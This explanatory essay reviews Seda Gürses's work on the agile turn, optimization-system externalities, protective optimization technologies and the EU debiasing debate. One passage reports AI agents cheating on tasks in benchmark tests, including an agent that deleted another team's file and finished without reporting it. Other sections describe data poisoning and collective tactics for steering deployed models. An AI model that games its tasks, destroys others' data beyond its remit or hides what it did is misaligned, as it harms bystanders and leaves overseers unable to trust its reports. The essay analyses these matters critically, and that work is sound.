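# Influence and Criticisms of Seda Gürses's Work on Optimization, Infrastructure and AI Governance

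## What does Gürses argue, and how does it differ from fairness and AI safety research?

Seda Gürses is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands and is affiliated with COSIC, a security research group at KU Leuven in Belgium. Gürses works in privacy engineering, which develops methods and tools for handling privacy during software development. In work written almost entirely with co-authors, Gürses argues that the harms of digital systems come largely from how companies produce software, what they optimize it for and who controls the infrastructure it runs on.

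Research on algorithmic fairness and AI safety also examines harm from automated systems and proposes technical remedies. Fairness researchers measure whether a system treats groups differently. Much of their work is debiasing, which means changing a dataset, model or output to reduce a statistical measure of unfairness between groups. Safety researchers try to keep AI systems from behaving in ways their designers did not intend. Gürses thinks both fields start too late, with an algorithm that already exists, and trust the company running it too much. She has also worked within the fairness field. Her TU Delft staff profile, *Dr. F.S. (Seda) Gürses*, lists a seat on the steering committee of FAT*, the main fairness conference (now called FAccT), and the co-chairing of its programme for critiques of the field.

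### The agile turn

The argument begins with a change in the software industry that Gürses and Joris van Hoboken, a scholar of information law, described in *Privacy after the Agile Turn*, a 2018 handbook chapter. They identified three shifts. Companies now deliver software as a service instead of selling it in a box. Programs and data have moved from personal computers to the cloud, meaning data centres run by providers. Developers have replaced long, separate phases of work with short cycles that repeat continuously. Gürses and van Hoboken call the whole change the "agile turn", after the "agile" methods of programming.

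In *Protective Optimization Technologies (POT)*, a 2018 talk at the conference of FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, Gürses used Microsoft Word to show what the move to services meant for users. (The title refers to tools with which affected people counter a system's harms from outside, without the provider's cooperation.) People who bought the boxed program paid once, installed it and had little more to do with Microsoft. Subscribers to its online successor, Office 365, deal with the company for as long as they use it, and a company that charges by use has to record who uses what. The licence therefore requires tracking, even if nobody wants to sell advertisements. Gürses stressed this because public debate tends to treat tracking as an advertising problem.

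Services also bring in third parties. The makers of a photo-album site will write the upload page and filters themselves but rent payment, login, maps and analytics from other companies. A visitor who sees one site may be dealing with hundreds of companies. One of Gürses's examples was FullStory, which lets a site's developers replay each visit, including what the visitor types into forms. Developers probably install it to find out where people get stuck, but Gürses's colleagues at Princeton showed that the recordings could expose login details. A site that depends on outside services must also monitor them, which adds another layer of tracking.

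The cloud matters because the code stays with its maker. When Microsoft released Windows 95, it had to hand the software over to customers. A cloud provider can release updates up to 50 times an hour or a day, depending on the company, and can watch what people do with each version. Gürses traced the model partly to a note that Jeff Bezos reportedly sent to Amazon's staff around 2001, which ordered every team to open its data and functions to others through service interfaces and may have led to Amazon's cloud business.

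The way developers work has also changed. Under the older "waterfall" method, a company wrote down what the software had to do, designed it, built it, tested it and handed it over, often two or three years later. Gürses says roughly two thirds of such projects failed outright or badly overran their budget or schedule. Agile developers release a small working piece, see how people react and adjust. Testing, which used to establish whether a program was correct, now often establishes how users respond, for instance in an A/B test, where a company gives two groups different versions and compares their behaviour. In the most original part of the chapter, Gürses and van Hoboken argue that data about users has become part of software development itself, apart from any plan to sell it.

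Each shift also weakens rules that lawmakers wrote for finished products. A law that assumes production has a clear beginning and end fits badly with a service that is never finished, and it is hard to say who is responsible for a bundle of services from many companies. The agile preference for working software over comprehensive documentation conflicts with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to document how they handle personal data. Two years before the talk, Gürses (2016) had said more bluntly, in *Privacy Research Paradigms Privacy Engineering and the Agile Turn*, that data protection dates from the time of mainframes.

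*Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso, 2020) illustrates this difficulty with a company that wants to bill drivers for road use without learning where they drove. The academic solutions assume that one team controls the whole system. Suppose the team instead rents one service to store client data and another to compute the bills. Calls to those services can reveal how many clients there are, so the team disguises the number of queries, using a method tuned to how the services currently run. Later the suppliers move to a cheaper cloud plan and handle fewer requests per minute. The team must then either slow its system down or protect its clients less, even though the suppliers have kept their promises and their published interfaces have not changed.

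All this is hard to dispute as a description of the industry, but it is weaker as an account of causes. The underlying research, which Gürses called exploratory, drew on interviews, conversations, industry white papers and legal literature. Such a study cannot show how much tracking each shift added. Kostova and colleagues also concede that services could in principle help privacy by dividing data among parties that each hold only a part.

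### Optimization systems and their externalities

A company that can watch its users continuously and change its software at any moment can pick a target, such as clicks or revenue, and keep adjusting the service towards it. Gürses and co-authors call this kind of digital service an optimization system. It continuously uses feedback from people and their surroundings to adjust itself towards the goal of its provider, the company that builds and runs it. Older information systems stored, moved and organized knowledge about the world, but an optimization system also changes the world it measures, as a navigation app does when it moves traffic from one road to another.

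The group calls the resulting harms externalities, a term from economics. An externality is a cost that a system imposes on users, non-users or the environment and that its provider does not bear. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018), a short position paper by Overdorf, Kulynych, Ero Balsa, Carmela Troncoso and Gürses, lists seven common kinds.

| Externality | What happens |
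|---|---|
| Disregard for non-users and environments | People who do not use the service fall outside what it optimizes |
| Disregard for certain users | "High-value" users get most of the benefit |
| Exploration risk | The provider learns from experiments while users and their surroundings carry the risk |
| Distributional shift | A system built on data from one setting fails in another |
| Unfair distribution of errors | The system favours the most likely answer and misclassifies minorities, while overall accuracy stays high |
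| Reward hacking | The system finds a shortcut to its target through actions that nobody intended |
| Mass data collection | The pursuit of accuracy concentrates data and power in a few companies |

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, is the group's standard example. It looks for the fastest route for each driver, which often means leaving a crowded highway for residential streets that cannot carry heavy traffic. Residents face noise and danger, and the town may have to repair and police its roads more often. Waze has no explicit channel for complaints from non-users harmed by its routes. Drivers may lose too. In the 2018 talk, Gürses cited Berkeley researchers who had found that such apps can help the individual driver while making overall congestion worse.

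Uber is a similar example involving workers. *AI is changing the fabric of society*, Edgeryders' write-up of a conversation with Gürses, says that Uber pays drivers only once they pick up a customer. This counts as efficient use of labour, but it leaves drivers to bear the cost of waiting time, sick leave and accidents.

Some entries on the list are harms to outsiders, which fits the economist's sense of an externality. Reward hacking is a way for a system to go wrong, and whether it harms outsiders depends on the case. Gürses also said in the talk that no optimization system exists without externalities. The examples show only that externalities are common, so the claim needs another premise, that no provider can ever fully account for the needs of everyone affected. The group argued for something close to that premise in its criticism of fairness research.

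### Why a fair algorithm may not give a fair result

Waze could give every group of drivers equally good routes, and so pass a fairness test, without helping the residents at all. To explain how this can happen, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, turned to Michael A. Jackson, a theorist of requirements engineering, the study of how engineers work out what a system has to achieve. Overdorf and Gürses were the remaining authors, and the paper took its final form in 2020. Jackson separates three descriptions:

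- *K*, the domain assumptions, describes the world before the machine arrives.
- *R*, the requirements, describes the state of the world that people want once the machine is in it.
- *S*, the specification, describes what the machine itself must do, in terms of the inputs and outputs it shares with the world.

An engineer should study the domain (*K*), settle the requirements (*R*) and derive the machine's specification (*S*) from them. If *K* is accurate and the derivation is sound, a machine that satisfies *S* will bring about *R*. According to Kulynych and colleagues, most fairness researchers begin with *S*, defining a property of an algorithm's inputs and outputs and guaranteeing that the algorithm has it. Because these researchers don't address *K* or *R*, their guarantee doesn't show that the algorithm will make the world any fairer.

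The group's main illustration is a hypothetical predictive-policing program that distributes officers across neighbourhoods. In the example, the program's specification is fair because it meets a standard such as an equal rate of false alarms in every area. But the police already operate in a way that controls minorities, and encounters with officers are more dangerous for minorities than for other people. Equal policing therefore harms minorities more, and minority areas may still receive too many patrols. Inspecting the algorithm will not reveal these problems, because they arise from *K*.

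Sometimes the problem is *R* itself. A face recognition system can be equally accurate for every skin colour and still take away the whole population's privacy. Overdorf and colleagues argue that if Uber matches drivers to riders so as to keep wages down, a fairness guarantee only ensures that drivers of all backgrounds get equally low wages. A fairness fix can also cause new harm when it requires the provider to collect more personal data.

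Kulynych and colleagues also state the problem mathematically. Let θ stand for the settings a provider can choose, *B*(θ) for the real benefit to everyone affected, and *B̂*(θ) for the provider's own model of that benefit. Assume a well-meaning provider. Among the settings that offer an efficient trade-off between its own gain and social benefit, it picks θ\*, the best by its own model. With perfect knowledge of *B* it would have picked θ°. The externality is the difference in real benefit:

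Δ*B* = *B*(θ\*) − *B*(θ°)

A negative Δ*B* means harm. For strictly concave functions, the authors show that Δ*B* grows roughly with the square of the error in the provider's model, as long as the error is small. They conclude that harm grows quickly as the model becomes less accurate. But the same relationship means that halving a small error cuts the harm to about a quarter, so a provider with a nearly correct picture of people's needs does little damage. The argument then depends on whether providers can get that close, and whether they want to.

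The group doubts that providers have the means or the incentive to fix the problems their systems cause. Niantic, which makes Pokémon Go, struggled to correct a map that placed fewer of the game's creatures in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods. Waze could hardly afford to account for every street's peculiarities. A provider also has little reason to fix such problems if it profits from leaving the costs with other people.

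Fairness researchers can reasonably reply that they already knew much of this. Overdorf and colleagues name exceptions to their criticism, including work by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that considers public safety as well as parity between groups, and work on fairness in systems that change over time. The closest parallel is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), in which Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and three co-authors described five traps that designers of fair algorithms can fall into. One is failing to model the entire system, including people, over which fairness is supposed to hold. Another is failing to see that the best solution may not involve technology. These two traps cover most of the Jackson argument, and two of the five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, are computer scientists from the fairness field. Gürses's group adds distrust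 of the provider, asking what happens when the company does not want to do better, whereas Selbst and colleagues wrote mainly for researchers and designers who want to improve their work.

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues defend technical work that admits its limits. They accept that computing cannot solve deep social problems alone, but argue that it can measure a problem, force people to state exactly what they want a system to do, show what technical fixes cannot achieve, and use a new technology to draw attention to an old injustice. A study that finds bias in a policing program may do nothing to repair the police, but it gives evidence to people who want the program scrapped. This seems a good answer to the harsher version of the criticism, in which Gürses described algorithmic fairness as "merely about tweaking algorithms". It does not answer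 the milder version, that a system can pass a fairness test and still be one that nobody should deploy, which Gürses later took into European policy debate in a report for the advocacy network EDRi.

### Accidents and intentions in AI safety

Overdorf and colleagues disagree with AI safety research about providers' motives. In their view, safety experts typically explain harm by saying that providers chose the wrong objective function (the quantity a system tries to maximize) or lacked good data. This treats harm as an accident of poor design that better tools for providers would remedy. Overdorf and colleagues object that the objective may be exactly the one the provider wanted. A company that makes money by pushing costs onto others does not need help stating its goals more precisely. They also worry that providers could escape responsibility by blaming machine learning, and cite a class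 action alleging that Facebook inflated the time users spent watching videos by as much as 900% to raise advertising revenue. The allegation does not prove that any provider has used this excuse.

For the accident framing, Overdorf and colleagues cite only a news report on the Facebook case and one work of safety research, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. That is weak evidence for a claim about what safety experts typically argue. They cite the same paper for reward hacking, one of the seven externalities they list, so they took at least one item from the field whose framing they reject. For distributional shift, they rely on other sources, such as reports of voice recognition that failed to understand women, although Amodei and colleagues discuss distributional shift too. Borrowing from safety research is consistent with their argument,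 because they call better design methods "absolutely necessary" and deny only that they are enough. Safety researchers can also study accidents without believing that all harms are accidental.

Some failures do look like real accidents. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on AI models. One test covers reward hacking by agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves. It measures how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a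 report.

A developer seems to gain nothing from this, since customers pay for finished work and an agent that tampers with the scoring or deletes a colleague's files is a worse product. So some failures are unintended, and the accident framing describes them well. Engineering also seems to matter. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs, and Google's commercial incentives were presumably much the same for both models, though they may differ in size and purpose.

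The incentive argument still applies to the later decision to release a model. Gray Swan tests models as companies release them, and one of those models cheated in well over half of its runs. The figures don't show whether Google knew the rate beforehand or thought it acceptable. But a company that earns money from a release, and bears only part of the harm when an agent misbehaves, has a reason not to wait for a better model. The deleted file belonged to people who had not asked the agent for anything, so its deletion was both an accident as Amodei and colleagues use the term and an externality as Gürses does.

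Safety researchers also worry about catastrophes, including human extinction. A web search found no statement by Gürses on catastrophic or existential risk. The closest is a passage in the 2018 talk where Gürses described alarm about AI as a "moral panic" that helps to create demand. Gürses argued that companies had already invested heavily in supply and needed cities, hospitals and schools to believe that the technology was coming whatever they did. Buyers who believe this will discuss how to limit the side effects, not whether to refuse the technology. The dangers Gürses listed, taken from the research institute AI Now, were lost jobs, bias and exclusion, damage to rights and liberties, and safety problems in critical infrastructure. They did not include extinction, so applying the remark to it would be a guess. In the same talk, Gürses compared waiting for AI to waiting for Godot. That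 comparison is dated now that Gray Swan can rank 20 working agents by how often they cheat, but the argument about manufactured demand does not depend on it.

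## Can people harmed by a system counter it from outside?

If a provider has neither the means nor the incentive to fix the harm its system causes, the people affected can wait for a law or act themselves. Kulynych and colleagues proposed protective optimization technologies (POTs) as tools for people who choose to act. An optimization system depends on input from the world, so people who control some of that input can influence what the system does. Ideally, a POT removes the harm. Otherwise it may reduce the harm, move it to where it does less damage, or provoke the provider into a reaction that exposes the provider's power over people.

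Many POTs existed before they had a name. Kulynych and colleagues collected 17 from academic research, art and everyday practice. Five of them show the range.

| System | Harm | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's pricing | Low wages | Drivers switch off the app together until fares rise |
| Advertising networks | Loss of privacy | AdNauseam, a browser tool, clicks on every advertisement |
| Pokémon Go | Few creatures in some areas | Players edit the public map OpenStreetMap |
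| Face recognition | Loss of privacy | People wear printed glasses that defeat the detector |
| Health insurance | High treatment costs | Doctors change claim codes to obtain higher payments |

Gürses told Phenomenal World, in *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019), that people who heard the group's talks would say they had been doing POTs already.

### Choosing the cheapest change

The gap in social benefit, Δ*B*, measures the harm a provider causes. To design a POT against that harm, Kulynych and colleagues write down an optimization problem with two levels:

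min over *x′* of { *C*(*x* → *x′*), −*B*ₚₒₜ(θ′) }, where θ′ = arg max over θ of *U*(*x′*, θ)

- *x* is the set of inputs the system would receive if nobody intervened, and *x′* is the set after people have changed some of them.
- *C*(*x* → *x′*) is the cost of making those changes.
- *U*(*x′*, θ) is the provider's gain from the settings θ when it receives the inputs *x′*.
- θ′ is the choice of settings that gives the provider the largest gain ("arg max" means the value at which a quantity is largest).
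- *B*ₚₒₜ(θ′) is the benefit to the affected people under those settings, as the POT's designers define it. The minus sign is there because minimizing a negative benefit maximizes the benefit.

The provider solves the inner problem, and the affected people solve the outer one by looking for a change to the inputs that takes few resources, knowing that the system will adjust to it. The provider in this model pursues only its own gain, so a POT has to make the harmful behaviour unprofitable. A more beneficial change usually takes more resources, so each of the two case studies sets either a target or a budget.

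### Slower streets in Leonia

Leonia, New Jersey, is near a bridge into New York City. As Waze became popular, it sent more and more rush-hour drivers through the town. Leonia briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, which turned out to be illegal.

Kulynych and colleagues worked out which streets the town could slow down instead. They represented Leonia as a network of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, each with an estimated travel time. They did not know Waze's routing algorithm, so they assumed that it would send drivers through the town whenever this was quicker than the highway. They then looked for the set of segments with the shortest total length that, if slowed, would leave no route through Leonia quicker than the highway. They minimized length because they reasoned that changes to longer roads disturb a town more. Operations researchers call this problem shortest-path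 network interdiction, and standard software can solve it. The town could slow the chosen streets with speed limits, traffic lights, stop signs or speed bumps.

With no changes, Waze starts routing drivers through Leonia once highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town can add up to 25% to the travel time on chosen segments, it keeps Waze traffic out until the highway slows to 26 mph. Increases of up to 75% keep it out until the highway slows to 19 mph. In Lieusaint, a larger town in France, increases of up to 75% lower the threshold from 16 mph to 10 mph. The authors calculated these figures from map data and did not try the changes on real streets.

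Slowing the town's roads also slows residents' own trips, and the people of Lieusaint would suffer more than those of Leonia. The authors also expect Waze to send the drivers elsewhere, so the harm probably moves to another town. If that town slows its roads too, everyone has slower streets. Once highway traffic stops altogether, the detour through town is faster whatever the council has done to its roads.

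Only a public authority can install speed bumps, but residents acting alone have cruder methods. Overdorf told Phenomenal World about people who reported nonexistent traffic jams on their own streets.

### Ten loans to change a bank's model

The second case study uses data poisoning, adding chosen examples to a system's training data to change what it learns. Attackers typically poison a model to make it less accurate. Kulynych and colleagues used it to correct a model's mistakes about people with little money in their accounts whom a bank had wrongly refused loans. In their scheme, volunteers with similar characteristics take out loans and repay them. When the bank retrains its model on the new records, the model becomes more likely to accept such borrowers.

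The authors used 1,000 German credit records to simulate a bank and trained its model on 800 of them. To choose which loans to add, they retrained the model once for each candidate loan, scored the effect and kept those with the best scores. They picked only loans that the existing model would grant, and the score penalized changes to decisions about other applicants. Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, cut wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. When they also added random loans by other customers before retraining, the reduction fell to seven.

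The ten loans also made the model approve more people who could not repay, and this effect rose sharply with the seventh loan. The bank bears that cost at first, but its attempts to protect itself could later hurt borrowers. The authors also doubt whether easier credit helps poor people at all, because lenders who price by risk charge them more. Gürses told Phenomenal World that lenders had given such people loans at high interest rates before the 2008 financial crisis, which then dispossessed many of them. Gürses found it hard to say whether a POT should help people into that system.

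The simulation also gave the volunteers access to the bank's data and let them test retrained models, which may not be possible in practice. Kulynych and colleagues defend this by arguing that poisoning often works on models the attacker has never seen, especially simple ones. Overdorf conceded in the interview that the attack might be unrealistic, since it requires a number of people to take out potentially bad loans. The Leonia study seems stronger, because a town can see its own streets and doesn't need the provider's data.

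### Who took up the idea

The paper by Kulynych and colleagues had 33 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, according to a September 2025 copy of TU Delft's research page. The count is only a rough indicator of influence, because a citing paper may do anything from using the paper's method to mentioning it in a list.

Vincent, Li and colleagues wrote that POTs had specifically informed their paper *Data Leverage* (2020), which they presented at FAccT in 2021. "Data leverage" is the power people have over technology companies because the companies' products depend on people's data. People can exert it by withholding or deleting data (a data strike), poisoning data, or giving data to a competitor. Many POTs are ways of exerting this power, but a POT counters a particular harm and may leave the company's policy unchanged, whereas data leverage is meant to make the company change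 its practices. POTs were one of several sources for the paper, which also drew heavily on earlier arguments that producing data is a kind of labour.

A larger body of research began with *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, by Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023). They asked how large a group must be to steer a company's model by changing its members' data together. Suppose the members put a rare signal, such as an unusual character, into their résumés and label those résumés with a skill they want the model to recognize. The group's "critical mass" is the smallest share of the population it needs to succeed. Hardt and colleagues proved that this share shrinks as the signal becomes rarer in everyone else's data, and as those data offer weaker evidence for a different label. In an experiment with almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, fewer than 100 altered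 résumés gave near-perfect success. Members who could change only the text and not the label needed a few hundred. Hardt and colleagues say a 2024 revision of the paper corrects their analysis of how the results depend on the classifier's own error.

The mathematics resembles that of POTs, since in both cases people change their data based on how they expect a company to optimize on it. But Hardt and colleagues cite POTs only once, in a list of work on beneficial uses of adversarial techniques, and present their theory as a way to understand strategies like those in *Data Leverage*. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) also begin their accounts of the field's origins with data leverage. If POTs influenced this research, they probably did so mostly through Vincent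 and colleagues.

Follow-up work has made the theory more practical. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) shows how a group can learn a good strategy from data and estimate its chances of success. One of its results implies that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. Battiloro and colleagues extend this to several groups at once and show how each can calculate a guaranteed minimum level of success with only partial knowledge of the others.

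Designers have used POTs for teaching. Cristina Cochior and Manetta Berends made *Bots as Digital Infrapunctures*, an online module about bots that relieve stress in digital infrastructure. Cochior and Berends (2020) explain in *About this Module* that they produced it for a course at Utrecht University and worked close to Varia, a Rotterdam organisation concerned with everyday technology. The section on Gürses, Varia's *Introduction* (2020), quotes the definition of a POT and adopts the idea of externalities and Jackson's view of a machine in its surroundings. The module draws substantially on this work, but it isn't independent evidence of influence, because Gürses took part. An earlier draft by Varia announces five video contributions in which Gürses answers the module's questions, including one about the limits of such interventions.

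### Arms races and retraining

Kulynych and colleagues themselves warn that if several parties deploy POTs against each other, the ones with the most knowledge and resources will probably win, and the people who most need protection will lose. Vincent and colleagues likewise note that machine-learning researchers and other technologists, already a fairly privileged group, are best placed to poison data. Groups can also undermine each other by accident. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with two groups pursuing separate goals. In some cases, groups that had succeeded almost every time alone saw their success rate fall to nearly 25% when both acted at once.

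Kulynych and colleagues reply that designers should build POTs for people with less power, which is more of an aim than an answer. Gürses gave a better answer in the interview, pointing to Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders who organized face to face as the most successful examples Gürses had seen. Switching off an app takes no knowledge of machine learning. This approach helps workers who can find each other, but it does much less for people refused a loan, who are unlikely to know who else the bank turned down.

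Providers can also retrain their models to resist poisoned data. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that make tiny changes to photographs before people post them, meant to mislead any face-recognition model that trains on the pictures. But a company can choose its training method after it has copied a photograph, when the person can no longer alter it. It can wait for a better model, and Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against one released in March 2021. The company can also run the public tool on other pictures and train a model to ignore the changes, which worked in the paper's tests too. The researchers warn that such tools may leave people worse off, because some will post pictures they would otherwise have kept private, and they see legislation as the only hope.

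Research on tools for artists suggests the same. Glaze alters images of artworks so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it keeps some of its effect after compression or moderate resizing. But later analyses found that its changes follow regular patterns, so they can be removed. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) points out that such tools act on the training data, whereas other methods control what a model generates. An artist can alter the data, but controlling generation usually requires access to the model.

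Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite POTs among the tools that let users fight back, but they tested only tools for disguising photographs. Their objection does not hold against every POT. A street with new speed bumps is slower, so Waze gains nothing by learning to ignore the change. The loans in the credit example are also real, although a bank that noticed the pattern could give them less weight. The objection is strongest against POTs that rely on false or disguised data, such as invented traffic jams.

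Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) discuss POTs by name in *Test-Time Collective Action*. Because users cannot control when or how a provider retrains its model, their method works on a model that is already trained. A group sends public images to the provider's classifier, records the outputs and uses them to train an imitation of the model. With the imitation, it calculates one small change for each category of image that the classifier often gets wrong. Affected users add that change to their own pictures before submitting them. In tests on three image datasets, groups of modest size closed most of the accuracy gap. People working alone needed up to 308 times as many queries for a similar result.

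Users have an advantage here because they act after the provider has chosen its model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already observed that this order favours the person evading a system. But Bhange and colleagues tested models that stayed fixed, and after the agile turn a provider can keep changing its model in response. The method also requires users to know the right answer in advance. Someone who wants a photograph tagged correctly knows what the tag should be, but nobody can be sure beforehand that an applicant will repay a loan.

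### Is this gaming the system?

Some people who heard the early talks called POTs unethical for interfering with other people's systems. Gürses, who recalled this in the interview without naming the critics, answered that "we're showing you how the system is messing with you". Gürses also asked why the critics had never questioned companies that build their services on taxpayer-funded infrastructure. Kulynych and colleagues add that POTs are intended for people with few other means of defence.

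This reply is fair when a provider complains, but less so when third parties do. Vincent and colleagues point out that poisoning involves deception and usually affects other users. Someone who lies on a dating site protects their own privacy but makes the service worse for everyone else. Poisoning could also damage systems that block hate speech or support medical decisions, and in the United States it may break computer-fraud law. The list of POTs includes doctors who change claim codes, which an insurer would probably call fraud. Leonia's speed bumps involve no deception, so the charge of gaming fits some POTs much better than others. Even honest POTs can shift harm onto outsiders, which is the group's own complaint about optimization systems.

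In the interview, Gürses called POTs "necessary" but insufficient against the money and infrastructure behind optimization. She also called them "a bit conservative" because they are designed on the assumption that the system will stay.

Bogdan Kulynych, the paper's first author, went further in *Who Owns Robustness?*, an invited talk in December 2025 at a workshop on algorithmic collective action at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract, Kulynych argues that the arms race "structurally favors the system owner" and that purely technical approaches should turn from evasion to audits. The same adversarial tools can test whether a system leaves people any way to change its decision. They could detect a credit-scoring system that will refuse an applicant no matter what they do, or an organ-transplant model that fails to give a patient priority no matter how ill they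 become.

Using protective optimization technologies (POTs) for audits narrows the original 2020 proposal, which already included exposing harm among their purposes. It also avoids part of the retraining problem, because the audit has worked if a bank responds by changing its model and accepting people it had no good reason to refuse. But the audit doesn't directly get anyone a loan, and if the bank ignores the result, someone else will have to make it act.

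## What did the critique of debiasing change in European AI policy?

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The proposal required providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. In *Beyond Debiasing* (September 2021), Agathe Balayn and Gürses argued that EU policymakers were relying on debiasing without understanding it or defining the problem it was meant to solve.

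Balayn, like Gürses, worked at TU Delft. The advocacy network European Digital Rights (EDRi) commissioned and reviewed their report, but the report includes a notice that "it is not an EDRi position" and may not reflect the views of all EDRi's members.

### What policymakers misunderstood

Balayn and Gürses compared six policy documents, including the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, its anti-racism action plan and the proposed Act. All six mentioned discrimination, but most did not define it. The documents used "discrimination", "equal access" and "structural inequalities" interchangeably. They all called for less biased datasets but gave developers little guidance on how to produce them.

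A developer has to choose one of more than 20 fairness measures before debiasing a system. Some compare groups, some compare similar individuals, and others test whether a characteristic such as race caused the result.

Later steps can bring bias back even after the dataset is fixed. Engineers often compress a model to save memory or energy, which can change how fairly it treats different groups. They also take a model trained for one purpose and train it further for another. If a government installs cheaper cameras than the ones that took the training pictures, its face recognition may stop recognising some people.

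Some biases have no ready measure. Google's image-recognition service labelled a thermometer as a gun more often when the hand holding it had dark skin. To catch this in advance, a tester would have needed a reason to check for it and pictures of many objects in hands of many skin colours.

Balayn and Gürses's charge of vagueness seems fair, but their charge that policymakers looked only at data is a little harsh. Their own tables record calls for repeated assessments in the White Paper and for monitoring throughout a system's life in the anti-racism plan. They also present all six documents as EU documents, although one came from the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body.

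### Who decides what is fair?

The second part of the argument is that debiasing lets providers decide what counts as discrimination. A made-up example shows why someone has to decide. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the bank's model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
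| Repayers approved | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved people who repay | 86% | 63% |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, so it is fair by one common measure. It fails a measure that compares approval rates, because the bank approves 56 people in group A and 38 in group B. It also fails a third measure, which requires approved applicants from both groups to be equally likely to repay.

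Correcting a disparity in one fairness measure can create a disparity in another. If the bank still approves 24 repayers in group B but wants 86% of its loans there to be repaid, it can approve only 4 of the group's 70 defaulters. Defaulters in group A are then three and a half times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. If the bank instead approves 56 people in group B, it must lend to at least 26 who cannot repay, because only 30 people in the group can.

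Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved in 2017 that such conflicts are unavoidable when the groups differ and the model makes mistakes. Balayn and Gürses overstate the result when they write that only one of the competing measures can hold at a time. The bank in the example satisfies two, since it treats repayers equally across groups, and defaulters too. But Balayn and Gürses are right in their main point that nobody can satisfy all the measures and somebody must choose among them.

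The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the program's overall error rate was about the same for both groups.

A bank will probably care most about the share of loans repaid, while a good borrower it turned down will care about the error rate. Balayn and Gürses object that EU policy lets the provider choose which measure to use, and that the provider can also design the test to get the result it wants. They cite a study of companies that sell software for screening job applicants. Some recorded gender only as male or female and did not check for discrimination by class or disability, which helped their products look fair.

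Balayn and Gürses write that debiasing concentrates power in providers "by design". They concede elsewhere that a public authority might make an informed choice of measure. If so, providers hold this power largely because the law doesn't address that choice, and lawmakers could take the power away without giving up debiasing.

### Harms that no dataset correction reaches

The third part concerns harms from producing and using AI that would remain even if every output were fair. Gruelling warehouse jobs, subprime loans and Uber's low wages are harmful even when they are distributed equally. Balayn and Gürses also look at the people who label training data and moderate content. They cite a study of 3,500 such workers in 75 countries, which found the work poorly regulated and poorly paid. Other harms include energy use, mining and public institutions' dependence on a few large technology companies.

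These harms are a good reason to regulate more than data, but they do not show that debiasing fails to reduce bias. A biased model would need the same electricity and the same data workers as a debiased one. The argument is stronger where debiasing requires more data about minorities, who may already be under heavy surveillance. Balayn and Gürses mention a start-up that agreed with Zimbabwe's government to collect pictures of people's faces without asking them.

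### The six recommendations

1. Policymakers should define the problem before they prescribe debiasing, explain the method's limits and have evaluators judge a system's purpose along with its outputs.
2. The law should limit providers' discretion. Independent auditors should check for bias, and hard limits should apply to the use of sensitive data.
3. Regulation should cover the whole supply chain, including workers, the environment and people who never use the system. It should ban systems built on racist pseudoscience, such as those that claim to detect criminality from a face.
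4. Affected people should be able to trigger audits, contest a system and obtain redress.
5. AI policy should deal with large technology companies' control of computational infrastructure.
6. Organisations that deploy AI should answer for its effects, and should have rights against the providers on whom they depend.

Balayn and Gürses would keep debiasing for the narrow applications it suits, and would use bias audits to screen for obvious problems before a broader review.

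### Who took it up?

EDRi used the findings in its campaign on the Act. In its launch text, *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, it called the work "a necessary contribution" to the policy debate and asked readers to sign its petition against biometric mass surveillance, which then had 59,000 signatures. EDRi also repeated that the work was not an EDRi position paper, but Biometric Update called it EDRi's report in *AI skeptics to lawmakers* (October 2021). Computer Weekly named Balayn and Gürses and quoted their conclusion about narrow uses.

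It is harder to show that the work changed what EDRi wanted. In 2020, EDRi published recommendations on AI and called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, and it joined a call for "red lines" in the Act before *Beyond Debiasing* came out. Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at EDRi, cites all three in the foreword. Balayn and Gürses therefore gave EDRi a further argument for prohibitions it already wanted.

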